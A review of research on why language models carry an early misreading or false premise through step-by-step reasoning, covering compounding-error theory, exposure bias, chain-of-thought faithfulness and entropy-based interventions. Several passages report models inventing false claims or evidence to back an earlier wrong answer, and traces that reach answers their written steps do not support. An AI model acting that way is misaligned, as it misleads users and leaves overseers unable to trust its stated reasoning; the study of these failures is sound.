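# Why language models often fail to revise an early wrong premise when they reason step by step

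## How a reasoning trace is written and what it means to revise one

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. It improves answers in mathematics, logic and many other fields, but it can also fail in a characteristic way: the model misreads the question or assumes something false in its opening lines, and every later line builds on the mistake, sometimes even after the reasoning contradicts it.

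It is hard to explain why an early mistake survives, because models recover from wrong steps almost every time in some experiments and hardly ever in others. The results depend a good deal on how a model generates text and on what a study counts as a recovery.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output y₁, …, yₙ is therefore a product:

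P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the model's own earlier output. The part of the trace written so far is called the prefix. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use "prefix" to mean the question plus the first few steps, and they point out that each new step depends on all earlier steps. Nothing in the prefix marks a line as a guess unless the model wrote that it was guessing.

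As a model writes a reasoning trace, it adds text but cannot delete any. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied models they had trained on synthetic school-maths problems, where each line of a solution starts by naming a quantity to compute. If the model names a quantity whose inputs it has not yet worked out, it "cannot go back and erase this sentence". People delete such mistakes before publishing, which may contribute to the problem, because models learn from published text and so see few examples of an error followed at once by its correction. The researchers had to add a way to delete errors from outside the model. After each sentence, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) checked for signs of an error. If it found any, the software went back to the end of the previous sentence and generated again, up to ten times per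 solution.

Ordinary generation has no such device, so a model can revise only by writing more text. It writes something like "wait, that is wrong" and continues differently, while the wrong line stays in the prefix. Jia and colleagues represent the argument as a graph, with statements as nodes and inferences as arrows between them. Straightforward reasoning only adds to the graph, but backtracking, in which the model abandons an earlier step and continues from a different one, can delete nodes. The current argument may therefore shrink while the text keeps growing. If the model does not backtrack, the error stays in the argument as well as in the text, and theories of compounding error start from this case.

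### Prompted and trained reasoning

In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that models reason better when a prompt gets them to write intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The technique changes only the prompt. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems as turning reasoning from a prompting problem into a training problem. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, or on long traces from another reasoning model.

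The resulting traces are long. For *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The median length was 7,309 words on the 2024 problems and 9,288 on the 2025 problems.

Reasoning traces also contain many second thoughts. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering something it wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a set of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during the model's reinforcement learning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) contrasts linear reasoning, which proceeds without checking, with backtracking reasoning, and attributes the two styles to training data from two different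 DeepSeek models. In models trained on a mixture of both, a different opening word, such as "Let" or "To", can change the structure, length and accuracy of the rest of the trace.

A word like "wait" is weak evidence of a revision. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts backtracking only where the trace contains an admission of error, a restart or a change of strategy. It excludes a "however" on its own and a comparison of two valid options. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, first tried to detect corrections by keyword but abandoned the method, partly because it sometimes counted a correction when the keyword was in text the researchers had inserted.

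### A misreading, followed to the end

A false premise can come from the question or from the model. A user who asks what year Sydney became the capital of Australia has supplied a false premise, and a model that answers with a year has failed to challenge it. This report is about the second case, where the question is sound and the model introduces the error itself. When a model misreads a sound question, it still has the correct statement in its input at every later step, unlike in the first case.

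*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) explains why having the correct value earlier in the text should help a model catch an error. If the model miscopies a number, the discrepancy with the original is evidence of the mistake. If it miscalculates a number and then repeats it, the text contains several instances of the wrong value and none of the right one. A misreading is a kind of miscopying, so it should be among the easier errors to catch.

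Take a short problem. A baker makes 80 rolls. She sells half of them in the morning and three quarters of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? Forty remain at noon, thirty of those go in the afternoon, and ten are left. Now suppose that a trace begins like this:

1. She sells half of the rolls in the morning and three quarters of the rolls in the afternoon.
2. Half of 80 is 40.
3. Three quarters of 80 is 60.
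4. Altogether she sells 40 + 60 = 100 rolls.

Line 1 has lost the words "of the rest". It is the early premise of this trace and also its failure onset, the first step that is wrong. Lines 2 to 4 contain no slip at all, given line 1. But line 4 is evidence against line 1, because nobody sells 100 rolls out of 80. Whether such evidence turns up is partly luck. Had the afternoon share been one quarter, the same misreading would have produced 60 rolls sold and 20 left, which looks perfectly sensible. (The right answer would be 30.)

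The trace may continue from line 4 with "so she sold out, and 0 are left." This is error propagation: later steps treat the error as true and carry it into the answer. Or the trace may continue, "wait, the question says three quarters of the rest," and recompute to get 10, which is an open correction. More strangely, it may never return to the misreading and still finish with 10, as if line 1 had been correct. Jia and Mu call this silent bypass, and they sort what models write after a wrong step into these three groups.

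It is much easier to tell whether an error has propagated than to distinguish open correction from silent bypass. Two people who independently labelled 500 continuations for Jia and Mu agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. But when the researchers had a language model do the labelling and varied only the wording of its instructions, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. A reported rate of "self-correction" therefore deserves more suspicion than a reported rate of propagation.

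### Three ways a revision can fail

**The error is not noticed.** Here, a model "notices" an error when its trace contains words that question the premise. Often the trace contains no such words, because each line agrees with the one before it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes such failures in a small reasoning model, where errors appear early and spread through locally coherent steps. The model may still hold information about an error that its trace does not question. In the maths models of Ye and colleagues, just after the model had named a quantity that it could not yet compute, a probe could detect this from the activations about 60% of the time. The model could not erase the line, and its training on error-free solutions had given it no examples of retracting one.

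**The model notes the error but does not correct it.** In the baker example, the model might write that 100 is more than 80, add that she must have baked a second batch, and still answer 0. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *TuringSpace* that open-weight models solving visual puzzles rarely corrected a wrong belief formed early, and instead made up evidence to support it.

In one AIME trace that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reproduce, the model reaches a contradiction with a known theorem, writes that its initial steps may be wrong, and then concludes that the mistake must be in how it expanded an expression. Its final answer was 134 instead of the correct 110. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes traces in which the model derives the same wrong condition and the same contradiction two or three more times before it finds the mistake. A contradiction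 shows that something is wrong but not which line is wrong, and the first wrong line may be much earlier.

Some researchers account for this gap in their scoring. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) cuts a solution off right after its first error, then checks separately whether the next step declares a mistake and whether the step after that is correct. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) score unresolved contradictions separately from backtracking.

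**The trace changes course but keeps its original answer.** Here the baker's trace works out that three quarters of the rest is 30, which leaves 10, but still gives 0 as its final answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) has a category for a similar failure, in which the trace reaches the correct solution but opens new lines of reasoning instead of committing to it. A trace can also switch to a different method but repeat the original misreading, which makes the old answer seem better supported. Anyone counting backtracks would record both as revisions. To catch the failure, a researcher has to compare answers, for instance by cutting the trace short at several points and making the model answer immediately.

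Studies may seem to disagree because they measure different parts of revision. Counting expressions of doubt measures noticing, while counting how often a model recovers the correct answer measures noticing, repair and follow-through together. The same model could score high on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

### Faithfulness

The text of a trace may be a poor record of what happened inside the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the process that produced the answer. Silent bypass is the clearest failure of faithfulness, because if the written lines lead to 0 and the answer is 10, something other than those lines produced the 10. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) classes silently corrected errors as unfaithful for this reason, but reports finding them only where the model had probably seen the question in training.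 A common test is to insert a mistake into a trace, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) applied it early on in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If the answer changes, the model was probably not ignoring the text. Jia and Mu caution that their own version of the test shows only whether the written steps constrain the answer, which a trace can do without describing the computation that produced it. For some commercial models, readers can't see the raw trace because the companies release summaries of the reasoning instead, as Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES*.

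### What counts as a step

Researchers must divide a trace into steps before they can say that an error came early or spread through ten steps, but there is no agreed way to do this. Belkhiter and colleagues observe that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. Most studies divide the trace at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which rejects using a language model instead because the boundaries shift from one run to the next and the model may alter the text. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that explicit validation of the blank-line rule remains limited, but cites human annotation in which paragraph breaks often matched changes of subgoal.

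Different ways of dividing a trace produce steps of very different sizes. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, used a language model to divide reasoning about sound recordings and got about six steps per trace. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted every non-empty line as a step and got medians of 330 and 405. The tasks and models also differ, but "an error in step 3" cannot mean the same thing in both studies. Findings can depend on how traces are divided. Zhai and colleagues report that, in six of their eight combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough for the model to give the right answer in at least half of the correct traces. How surprising that is depends on how much reasoning fits into one step, and their procedure merges any fragment shorter than 12 words into the step before it. The division rule can also affect which problems are included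 in a study. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a requirement of at least two steps excluded no problems for some models and 14.0% for another.

Researchers also differ on which steps to call wrong after an error. Jia and colleagues hold that, in reasoning without backtracking, a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. Zhao and colleagues mark a later step wrong only if it adds an error or relies on the earlier one as fact. Line 2 of the baker's trace, "half of 80 is 40", is therefore part of a wrong prefix under Jia's rule but a correct step under Zhao's. Both rules put the first error at line 1, so its position is safer to compare across studies than the number of wrong steps.

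## Theoretical reasons why an early error should persist

The best-known theoretical argument about errors in language models starts from the observation that if a model never repairs a wrong step, the chance that its reasoning trace is still sound can only fall as the trace grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the familiar form of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who wrote in May 2023 that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it, are "exponentially diverging and doomed".

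### The compounding argument

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, given that the steps before it were sound. The chance that n steps in a row contain no error is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With illustrative values of e = 0.02 and n = 50, this comes to about 0.36, and with n = 100, about 0.13. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a version for tokens, assuming that a question has exactly one correct response and that the error rate is the same at every token. At 1% per token, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is about 87%.

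The arithmetic correctly gives the chance that a trace contains no error, but this equals the chance of a right final answer only if errors are never repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier mistake. This holds if distance means the number of mismatched tokens, since a model cannot delete what it has written, but not if distance means the difference between final answers. A baker's trace that contains a misreading of the question, but later corrects it and recomputes the answer, ends with 10 rolls, as an error-free trace does.

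*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) derives exponential growth differently. It sums, over every token in the trace, the gap in log-probability between the model's most likely token and the token actually drawn. This total measures how far the trace has departed from the model's most likely tokens. If the misreading is the most likely first line, its gap is zero even though the answer is still wrong.

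Gan, Liao and Liu (2025) describe a much steeper decline in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*. They posit a hidden thought behind each written step and measure how much information about the thought the step fails to convey. They call the running total of these losses snowball error. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then gives a minimum probability that the thought can't be reconstructed from the step. But this minimum depends on the average loss over the earlier steps, so it rises along the trace only if later steps lose more than earlier ones, which Gan and colleagues assume. Their definition of error also leaves out misreading the question, because a model that misreads the baker problem and clearly writes down its misreading loses no information between thought and text.

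Gan and colleagues then extend this to whole solutions by requiring every step to be correct, with no repair. They set the probability that step l is correct at λ·exp(−l), capped at 1. They chose this form for convenience and say their conclusions also hold under a looser one. Taken literally, it is far too pessimistic. If λ is just large enough to make the first ten steps certain to be correct, the probabilities for steps 11, 12 and 13 are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. A 13-step solution would then succeed about once in 400 attempts, whereas reasoning models regularly reach correct answers after hundreds of lines.

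Gan and colleagues also tested three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Longer responses shared less information per token with the reference answer and earned lower quality scores. Difficulty could explain some of this, because harder problems tend to need longer responses. The per-token figure also falls whenever a fixed amount of information is spread over more tokens. The researchers split the results by difficulty, which helps test the first explanation but not the second.

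### Adding a repair rate

Now let a wrong trace become sound again with probability r at each step. The trace moves back and forth between two states, and in the long run the moves in each direction must balance: e times the share of sound states equals r times the share of wrong ones. This gives

long-run share of sound states = r / (e + r)

With illustrative values of e = 0.02 and r = 0.10, the share of sound states levels off at about 0.83, and a trace has nearly reached that level after 50 steps. Without repair, the share was 0.36 at that point and still falling. Any repair rate above zero keeps the share from falling to zero, and even a rate of 0.02 keeps half the states sound in the long run.

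In practice, reasoning traces do leave wrong states. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the last quarter of each trace and had the model write it again, using five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the model gave the same answer again in 14% to 62% of cases where the original was wrong, and in 45% to 96% of cases where it was right. So a wrong trace is often not trapped, even three quarters of the way through. However, these figures don't show how often the models repaired an error, because the new answer may be wrong in a different way, and some of the original errors must have occurred in the discarded quarter.

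If the repair rate r is constant, early errors should be the least harmful, contrary to the view that they are especially harmful, because they leave the most steps for repair. An error in step 1 of a 50-step trace leaves 49 steps in which to repair it, while an error in step 45 leaves five. At r = 0.02, about 37% of errors survive 49 steps and 90% survive five. At r = 0.10, the figures are 0.6% and 59%.

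If experiments show that early errors do more harm, repair must get harder as later steps come to depend on the error. It might get harder because the model has more to correct. Right after line 1 of the baker's trace, the model has only one line to correct. After line 4, it has to withdraw the misreading, the 60 rolls and the total of 100, and the lines in between are all consistent with the misreading. If the chance of repair starts at 10% and halves with every step, about 82% of errors survive five steps and 81% survive 49, so the extra steps repair very few errors.

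Even this only cancels the extra chances for repair that an early error gets. It can't make early errors outlast late ones, because an error can't be more likely to survive 49 steps than five. Early errors would be worse than late ones only if they were harder to repair from the start or did more damage while they lasted. Misreading the question could plausibly meet both conditions, since it defines the task for every line that follows.

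### A few decisive tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues attack a different part of the compounding argument, the uniform error rate. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and context largely determine. The chance of a correct output becomes roughly

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on the others, approaches zero as context builds up. If k stops growing at some point, reliability stops falling with length. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, reliability declines as a power of n, which is far slower than exponential decay.

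The weak point is how k, the number of key tokens, grows with output length. In the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed, the chance of a correct output still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. For example, if the error rate is 1% on key tokens and zero elsewhere, an output of 1,000 tokens (90 of them key) is correct about 40% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens (900 key) only about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than length, and they call their framework a synthesis rather than a derivation. Nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

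They also cite majority voting, in which a model solves the same problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. In an earlier study, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points, which would be hard to explain if every attempt failed in the same way. But that result comes from combining separate attempts, so it is only weak evidence that a model can correct an error within a single attempt.

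According to this reply, most slips, such as an odd synonym, have no later effect. But an error on a key token, such as one that sets an early premise, moves the model into a different region of its internal representations. The following tokens then fit the wrong choice, so the output is fluent but wrong. Harmful errors would therefore be rarer than if every slip mattered, but no easier to undo.

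### Whether later steps test the premise

A repair rate is a single number, and it would help to know what determines it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, offer a model in which repair depends on how well each step is aimed. They represent the current estimate of the answer as a point in space. Each reasoning step poses a sub-question, gets some evidence from it and moves the estimate. If b_k is the distance and direction from the truth after step k, then

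b_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) b_{k−1} + noise

Here γ_k, between 0 and 1, measures how far the estimate moves in response to new evidence. The alignment α_k, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question targets what is still wrong. For example, if γ = 0.2 and we ignore the noise, 12% of an initial error remains after 20 steps when α = 0.5. All of it remains when α = 0, and it grows almost sevenfold when α = −0.5.

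In this model, then, later steps normally repair an early error, which lasts only if they don't test it. That fits the baker's trace, where lines 2 and 3 never test the reading in line 1. But the equation treats alignment as a separate quantity, so it doesn't make a misreading at step 1 worsen the alignment of step 2. A theory of early commitment would need to include that effect.

Jin and colleagues also derive an ideal reasoning length, up to which more steps reduce error and beyond which they increase it. If γ stays constant and α varies only at random around a fixed average, the expected squared error follows a recursion of the form E_k = aE_{k−1} + c, with a and c constant, so it can move in only one direction. For error to fall and then rise, later steps must be worse aimed or make larger moves than earlier ones.

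Their experiments used chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack, each with hidden rules that a model had to work out from a short record of play. Some rules were ordinary, while others were invented, such as a poker rule under which five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. Most of the eight models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one invented chess rule, models without built-in reasoning such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

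The comparison is flawed because it used different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. For instance, it compared DeepSeek-V3 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a far smaller model. The analysis of failed traces is more informative. Mistakes in solving a sub-question made up about 80% or more of failures. The most common kind, at 40% to 61%, was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces, which looks like a wrong premise about the type of puzzle. Jin and colleagues conclude that early errors of this kind carry through the trace, but their counts are by type and do not show where in the trace each failure began.

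Accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40% when the models were prompted with a template for breaking down the task, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The template made the models check candidate rules against new cases, which is one way to have a reasoning step test the premise.

### Training on correct text

One proposed cause of poor repair is the way language models are trained. During training, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the real tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. During generation, it predicts from its own tokens, including any errors. A model trained only on real text, where corrections are scarce, may therefore do badly once its own text contains a mistake. This problem is called exposure bias. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites earlier work that uses the term "self-delusion"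 for a model's reliance on its own faulty output.

Direct tests of exposure bias found less damage than expected. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a small transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue openings taken from either real text or its own output. If errors accumulate, real openings should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. The advantage stayed below 1% on five automatic measures of quality and diversity, for openings of 20 to 60 words. The model still wrote fairly good prose when they shuffled the words of the opening.

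The study is evidence against the idea that all output degrades with length. It is weaker evidence about wrong premises, because an encyclopaedia article can continue in many acceptable ways. The measures also did not test whether a conclusion was correct, and text that follows a false sentence can still read well.

Theoretical results are similarly divided on whether teacher forcing must make errors compound. This is an old problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a self-driving car drifts slightly, reaches a position absent from the expert's recordings, and drifts further. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that this is avoidable in principle. If the class of possible models includes one that matches the expert exactly, training with the usual objective can find it without needing more examples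 for longer tasks, as long as the total reward available stays the same. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as tasks got longer.

However, no model matches the whole internet exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the match is imperfect, training can pick a model whose error grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the same class contains a better model. They prove that some other training method could avoid this in principle, but that no objective that adds up per-token losses can avoid it in every case.

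Foster and colleagues also define recoverability, a formal quantity related to the repair rate. It is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. By this measure the baker's misreading is almost harmless, since any careful reader could correct it at line 2, but in practice the model writes line 2 itself and may not correct it.

### A wrong first step that training produces

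In the compounding account, a model is nearly right at every step and eventually makes an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing can also make the very first step a guess. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a centre. The model receives the connections in random order, the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The task is easy if the model works backwards, because only one path leads from the goal to the centre.

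During training, the model receives the correct path so far as input. It can therefore predict the third point by looking up which point follows the second, and it can predict every later point on the arm the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Only the first point after the centre requires finding the goal. Once the model has learned to predict the other points by lookup, they no longer help it learn to plan, and the first point becomes very hard to learn.

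The researchers trained several models on up to 200,000 examples until the training accuracy was perfect. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing an arm at random, scoring about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time. Training on reversed paths largely removed the failure. A training method that hid the earlier points, so that the models couldn't use the trick, worked on some of the easier graphs.

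This is the closest theoretical counterpart to an early wrong premise. The first step is wrong, each later step is correct given the one before, and the last step fails to reach the goal. The training paths contain no wrong turn followed by a return, so the models had no example of backtracking to copy. It is uncertain how far the result extends to ordinary reasoning, because there a model can explore one arm, reject it and try another before giving an answer, which the task did not allow.

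A model can also correct errors while it generates text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that redraws a token after the model has generated the next one, since a token is easier to predict with text on both sides. Under certain conditions, this reduces the overall error. The method works within a window of neighbouring tokens, so it is better suited to correcting local errors than a wrong premise from many lines earlier.

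### Consistency with text already written

A model may continue in line with an error even if it is able to recognise it. Zhang, Press and colleagues showed this in 2023 with ChatGPT and GPT-4, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a given state and college ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. These questions generally take several steps to work out, but the models usually answered first and explained afterwards. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's responses and 96% of GPT-4's.

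Average accuracy was 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. After a wrong answer, the models regularly gave a false claim to support it. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so missing knowledge does not explain most of them.

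Within each set, the correct answer was always the same (every number was prime, for example), so a bias towards one answer could greatly lower accuracy. The right response to a check on a false claim was generally no, which would raise the score of a model inclined to say no. The contrast between the two sessions still matters, because the model had produced the claim in one and rejected it in the other.

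Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to produce continuations that fit the text so far. After "No, 9677 is not prime", the likely continuation is a factorisation, which would be false because 9677 is prime. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect through learned associations between pieces of text, where a false premise in the context strengthens the association with a false outcome.

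Reasoning before answering removes much of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models answered every senator question correctly, and error rates fell to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures included a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward connections when it had two, then listed a third that did not exist. The early commitment was to an intermediate step instead of the answer. Current reasoning models write at length before they answer, so the yes-or-no result is mainly of historical interest, but the flight example still illustrates the kind of error discussed here.

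### Rewards for the final answer and the spectral account

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer might also protect early errors, because the reward does not identify which step was wrong. If the baker's trace misreads the question and answers 0, training tends to make all its lines less likely, including the correct "half of 80 is 40". If the trace reaches 10 by silent bypass, training reinforces the misreading along with the other steps. But the same training can also strengthen repair, because correcting a mistake can turn a failed trace into a rewarded one. Theory alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

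Language models correct an error more readily when it comes from someone else than when it is in their own output. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, attribute this blind spot to how a small disturbance in a model's internal state spreads. If h_t is the state at step t, the matrix J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next, and the product of these matrices gives the effect over the whole trace. The spectral radius of the product, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, shows whether repeated application makes a disturbance grow or fade. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when the radius is at least 1, and that rewards for correct outcomes push it below 1, which would remove the blind spot.

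The proof does not support such a strong claim. It equates a growing disturbance with one that the model cannot detect, but a large disturbance could be easier to detect. A fading disturbance may mean only that the error no longer affects the state, not that the model has noticed it. The equation for h_t also describes how a transformer adds to its state from layer to layer within one token, whereas information travels between tokens through attention to earlier positions and through the written text. Once an error is in the text, the model processes the same tokens whoever wrote them, apart from any markers of who is speaking. The difference that the proof derives between the model's own errors and external ones comes from representing the first as a disturbance of the state and the second as a token.

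A second theorem gives the minimum strength that a prompt such as "Wait" must have to produce a correction. This minimum is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the spectral radius. The theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but the formula then gives zero or a negative number, which sets no real minimum. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge this, and they check the formula at ρ = 0.95, where their first theorem predicts no blind spot.

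The reported numbers are another reason for doubt. The paper gives a baseline blind-spot rate of 64.5% across four language models, but its figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The 64.5% matches the average that an earlier study reported for fourteen other models. Petrova and Vejsiu cite the two low rates as evidence that outcome rewards help, because they class those two models as trained by reinforcement learning. But one of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating R1's traces and received no such reward itself. If its rate of 9.8% is accurate, imitating traces that contain corrections may be enough to produce a low rate.

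## What unaided reasoning traces show about where errors begin and whether they are undone

Theory doesn't settle whether early errors do more damage than late ones, or how often models repair them. The most direct evidence comes from traces that models wrote without interference. Researchers look for the first wrong step or the first answer in each trace, then track what happens next.

### Where errors begin

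*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* examines traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from two American math competitions, the AIME and the easier AMC. The researchers split each trace into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, judged every segment, and people checked the quality of its labels. A segment was invalid if it introduced an error that kept the trace from the correct answer, and a failure onset was any invalid segment that came directly after a valid one. More than 85% of failure onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace.

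Wrong traces were also much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra text came after the onset. This text generally stayed plausible line by line and consistent with the wrong premise, which the researchers call an "epistemic spiral". In 43.5% of the traces, the judge marked only one segment as invalid, as it would in the baker's trace, where only line 1 contains a slip.

The 85% figure probably makes errors look earlier than they are, because it gives their position as a share of the whole trace. If a model goes wrong in segment 24 of what would have been a 40-segment solution, the error is 60% of the way through. But if the error leads the model to write 80 segments, segment 24 is only 30% of the way through and counts as early. Wrong traces do keep growing after the error begins, so some of the clustering must come from the added length. Counting segments from the start would avoid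 the problem.

The definition also excludes errors that the model repaired, since they did not keep it from the correct answer. The study therefore shows where fatal errors begin, but it doesn't show that early errors tend to be fatal. A model that made ten early errors for every late one, and repaired nine in ten of both kinds, would still have most of its fatal errors near the start. The analysis is also limited to one small model, one subject and one AI judge.

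### Uncertainty at the onset

The same researchers measured how uncertain the model was at each point. They used entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities p that the model gives to each possible next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Average entropy per segment rose sharply at failure onsets compared with the surrounding segments, and it was higher in invalid segments generally. So when the model went wrong, it often gave substantial probability to another continuation. These results are averages, so the model may still write some misreadings with complete confidence, and those would be the hardest to detect from probabilities.

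If other continuations were likely, some might have led to the right answer. To test this, the researchers generated several new continuations from the last valid segment before the onset of each error. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one reached the correct answer. They conclude that many failures come from a particular choice rather than from missing knowledge.

In the rest of the failed traces, nearly 80%, every new attempt still failed even though the researchers had deleted the wrong step. Being stuck with that step therefore can't explain these failures. The model may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may have made the same mistake each time. The successful cases don't show a model recovering from an error either, since the researchers had removed the error first.

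### Regenerating the end of a trace

Iwase and colleagues kept the first three quarters of each trace, including any early error, and had the model regenerate the rest. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model reached its original answer again more often when that answer was right than when it was wrong, by 7 to 60 percentage points. The averages cover only problems on which the model had produced both right and wrong answers, so the gap is not simply due to right answers coming from easier problems.

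Iwase and colleagues call this signal prefix consistency and use it to improve majority voting. An answer that appears in both the original and the rewritten trace gets a full vote, and an answer that appears in only one of them gets a smaller one. Let r_C be the chance that a right answer comes back and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. If a question has only two possible answers, ordinary voting settles on the right one when more than half of the original traces reach it. The weighted vote needs a share of only

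r_W / (r_C + r_W)

On a set of olympiad science problems, the two rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were 66.0% and 22.3%. At those rates, the right answer would win if just over a quarter of the original traces reached it. Across all 20 combinations, the weighted vote typically matched ordinary voting's best accuracy with between a fifth and a quarter as many tokens.

Part of the gap between right and wrong traces would exist even if the earlier text had no influence, so the gap alone doesn't show that wrong traces are less settled. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time, and whose wrong answers vary widely, will repeat a right answer 70% of the time and any particular wrong answer only rarely. The selection of problems also leaves out every problem that the model always gets wrong, where a false premise would be most firmly established.

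### Intervening where the model is uncertain

The researchers who found the entropy spikes used them to build GUARD, a method that intervenes while a model is writing. At each paragraph break, GUARD compares the entropy of the next token with the entropies so far in the trace. If it is above their 90th percentile, the model writes three continuations of 200 tokens each. One carries on as normal, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. When less than a fifth of the 10,000-token budget remains and the model is about to write "Wait", GUARD instead makes it stop reasoning and answer.

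GUARD raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and used far fewer tokens than a vote over four complete attempts.

| Model | Ordinary generation | Vote over four attempts | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% (6,600 tokens) | 42.6% (24,400 tokens) | 45.0% (7,300 tokens) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% (6,000 tokens) | 53.4% (21,800 tokens) | 59.8% (6,700 tokens) |
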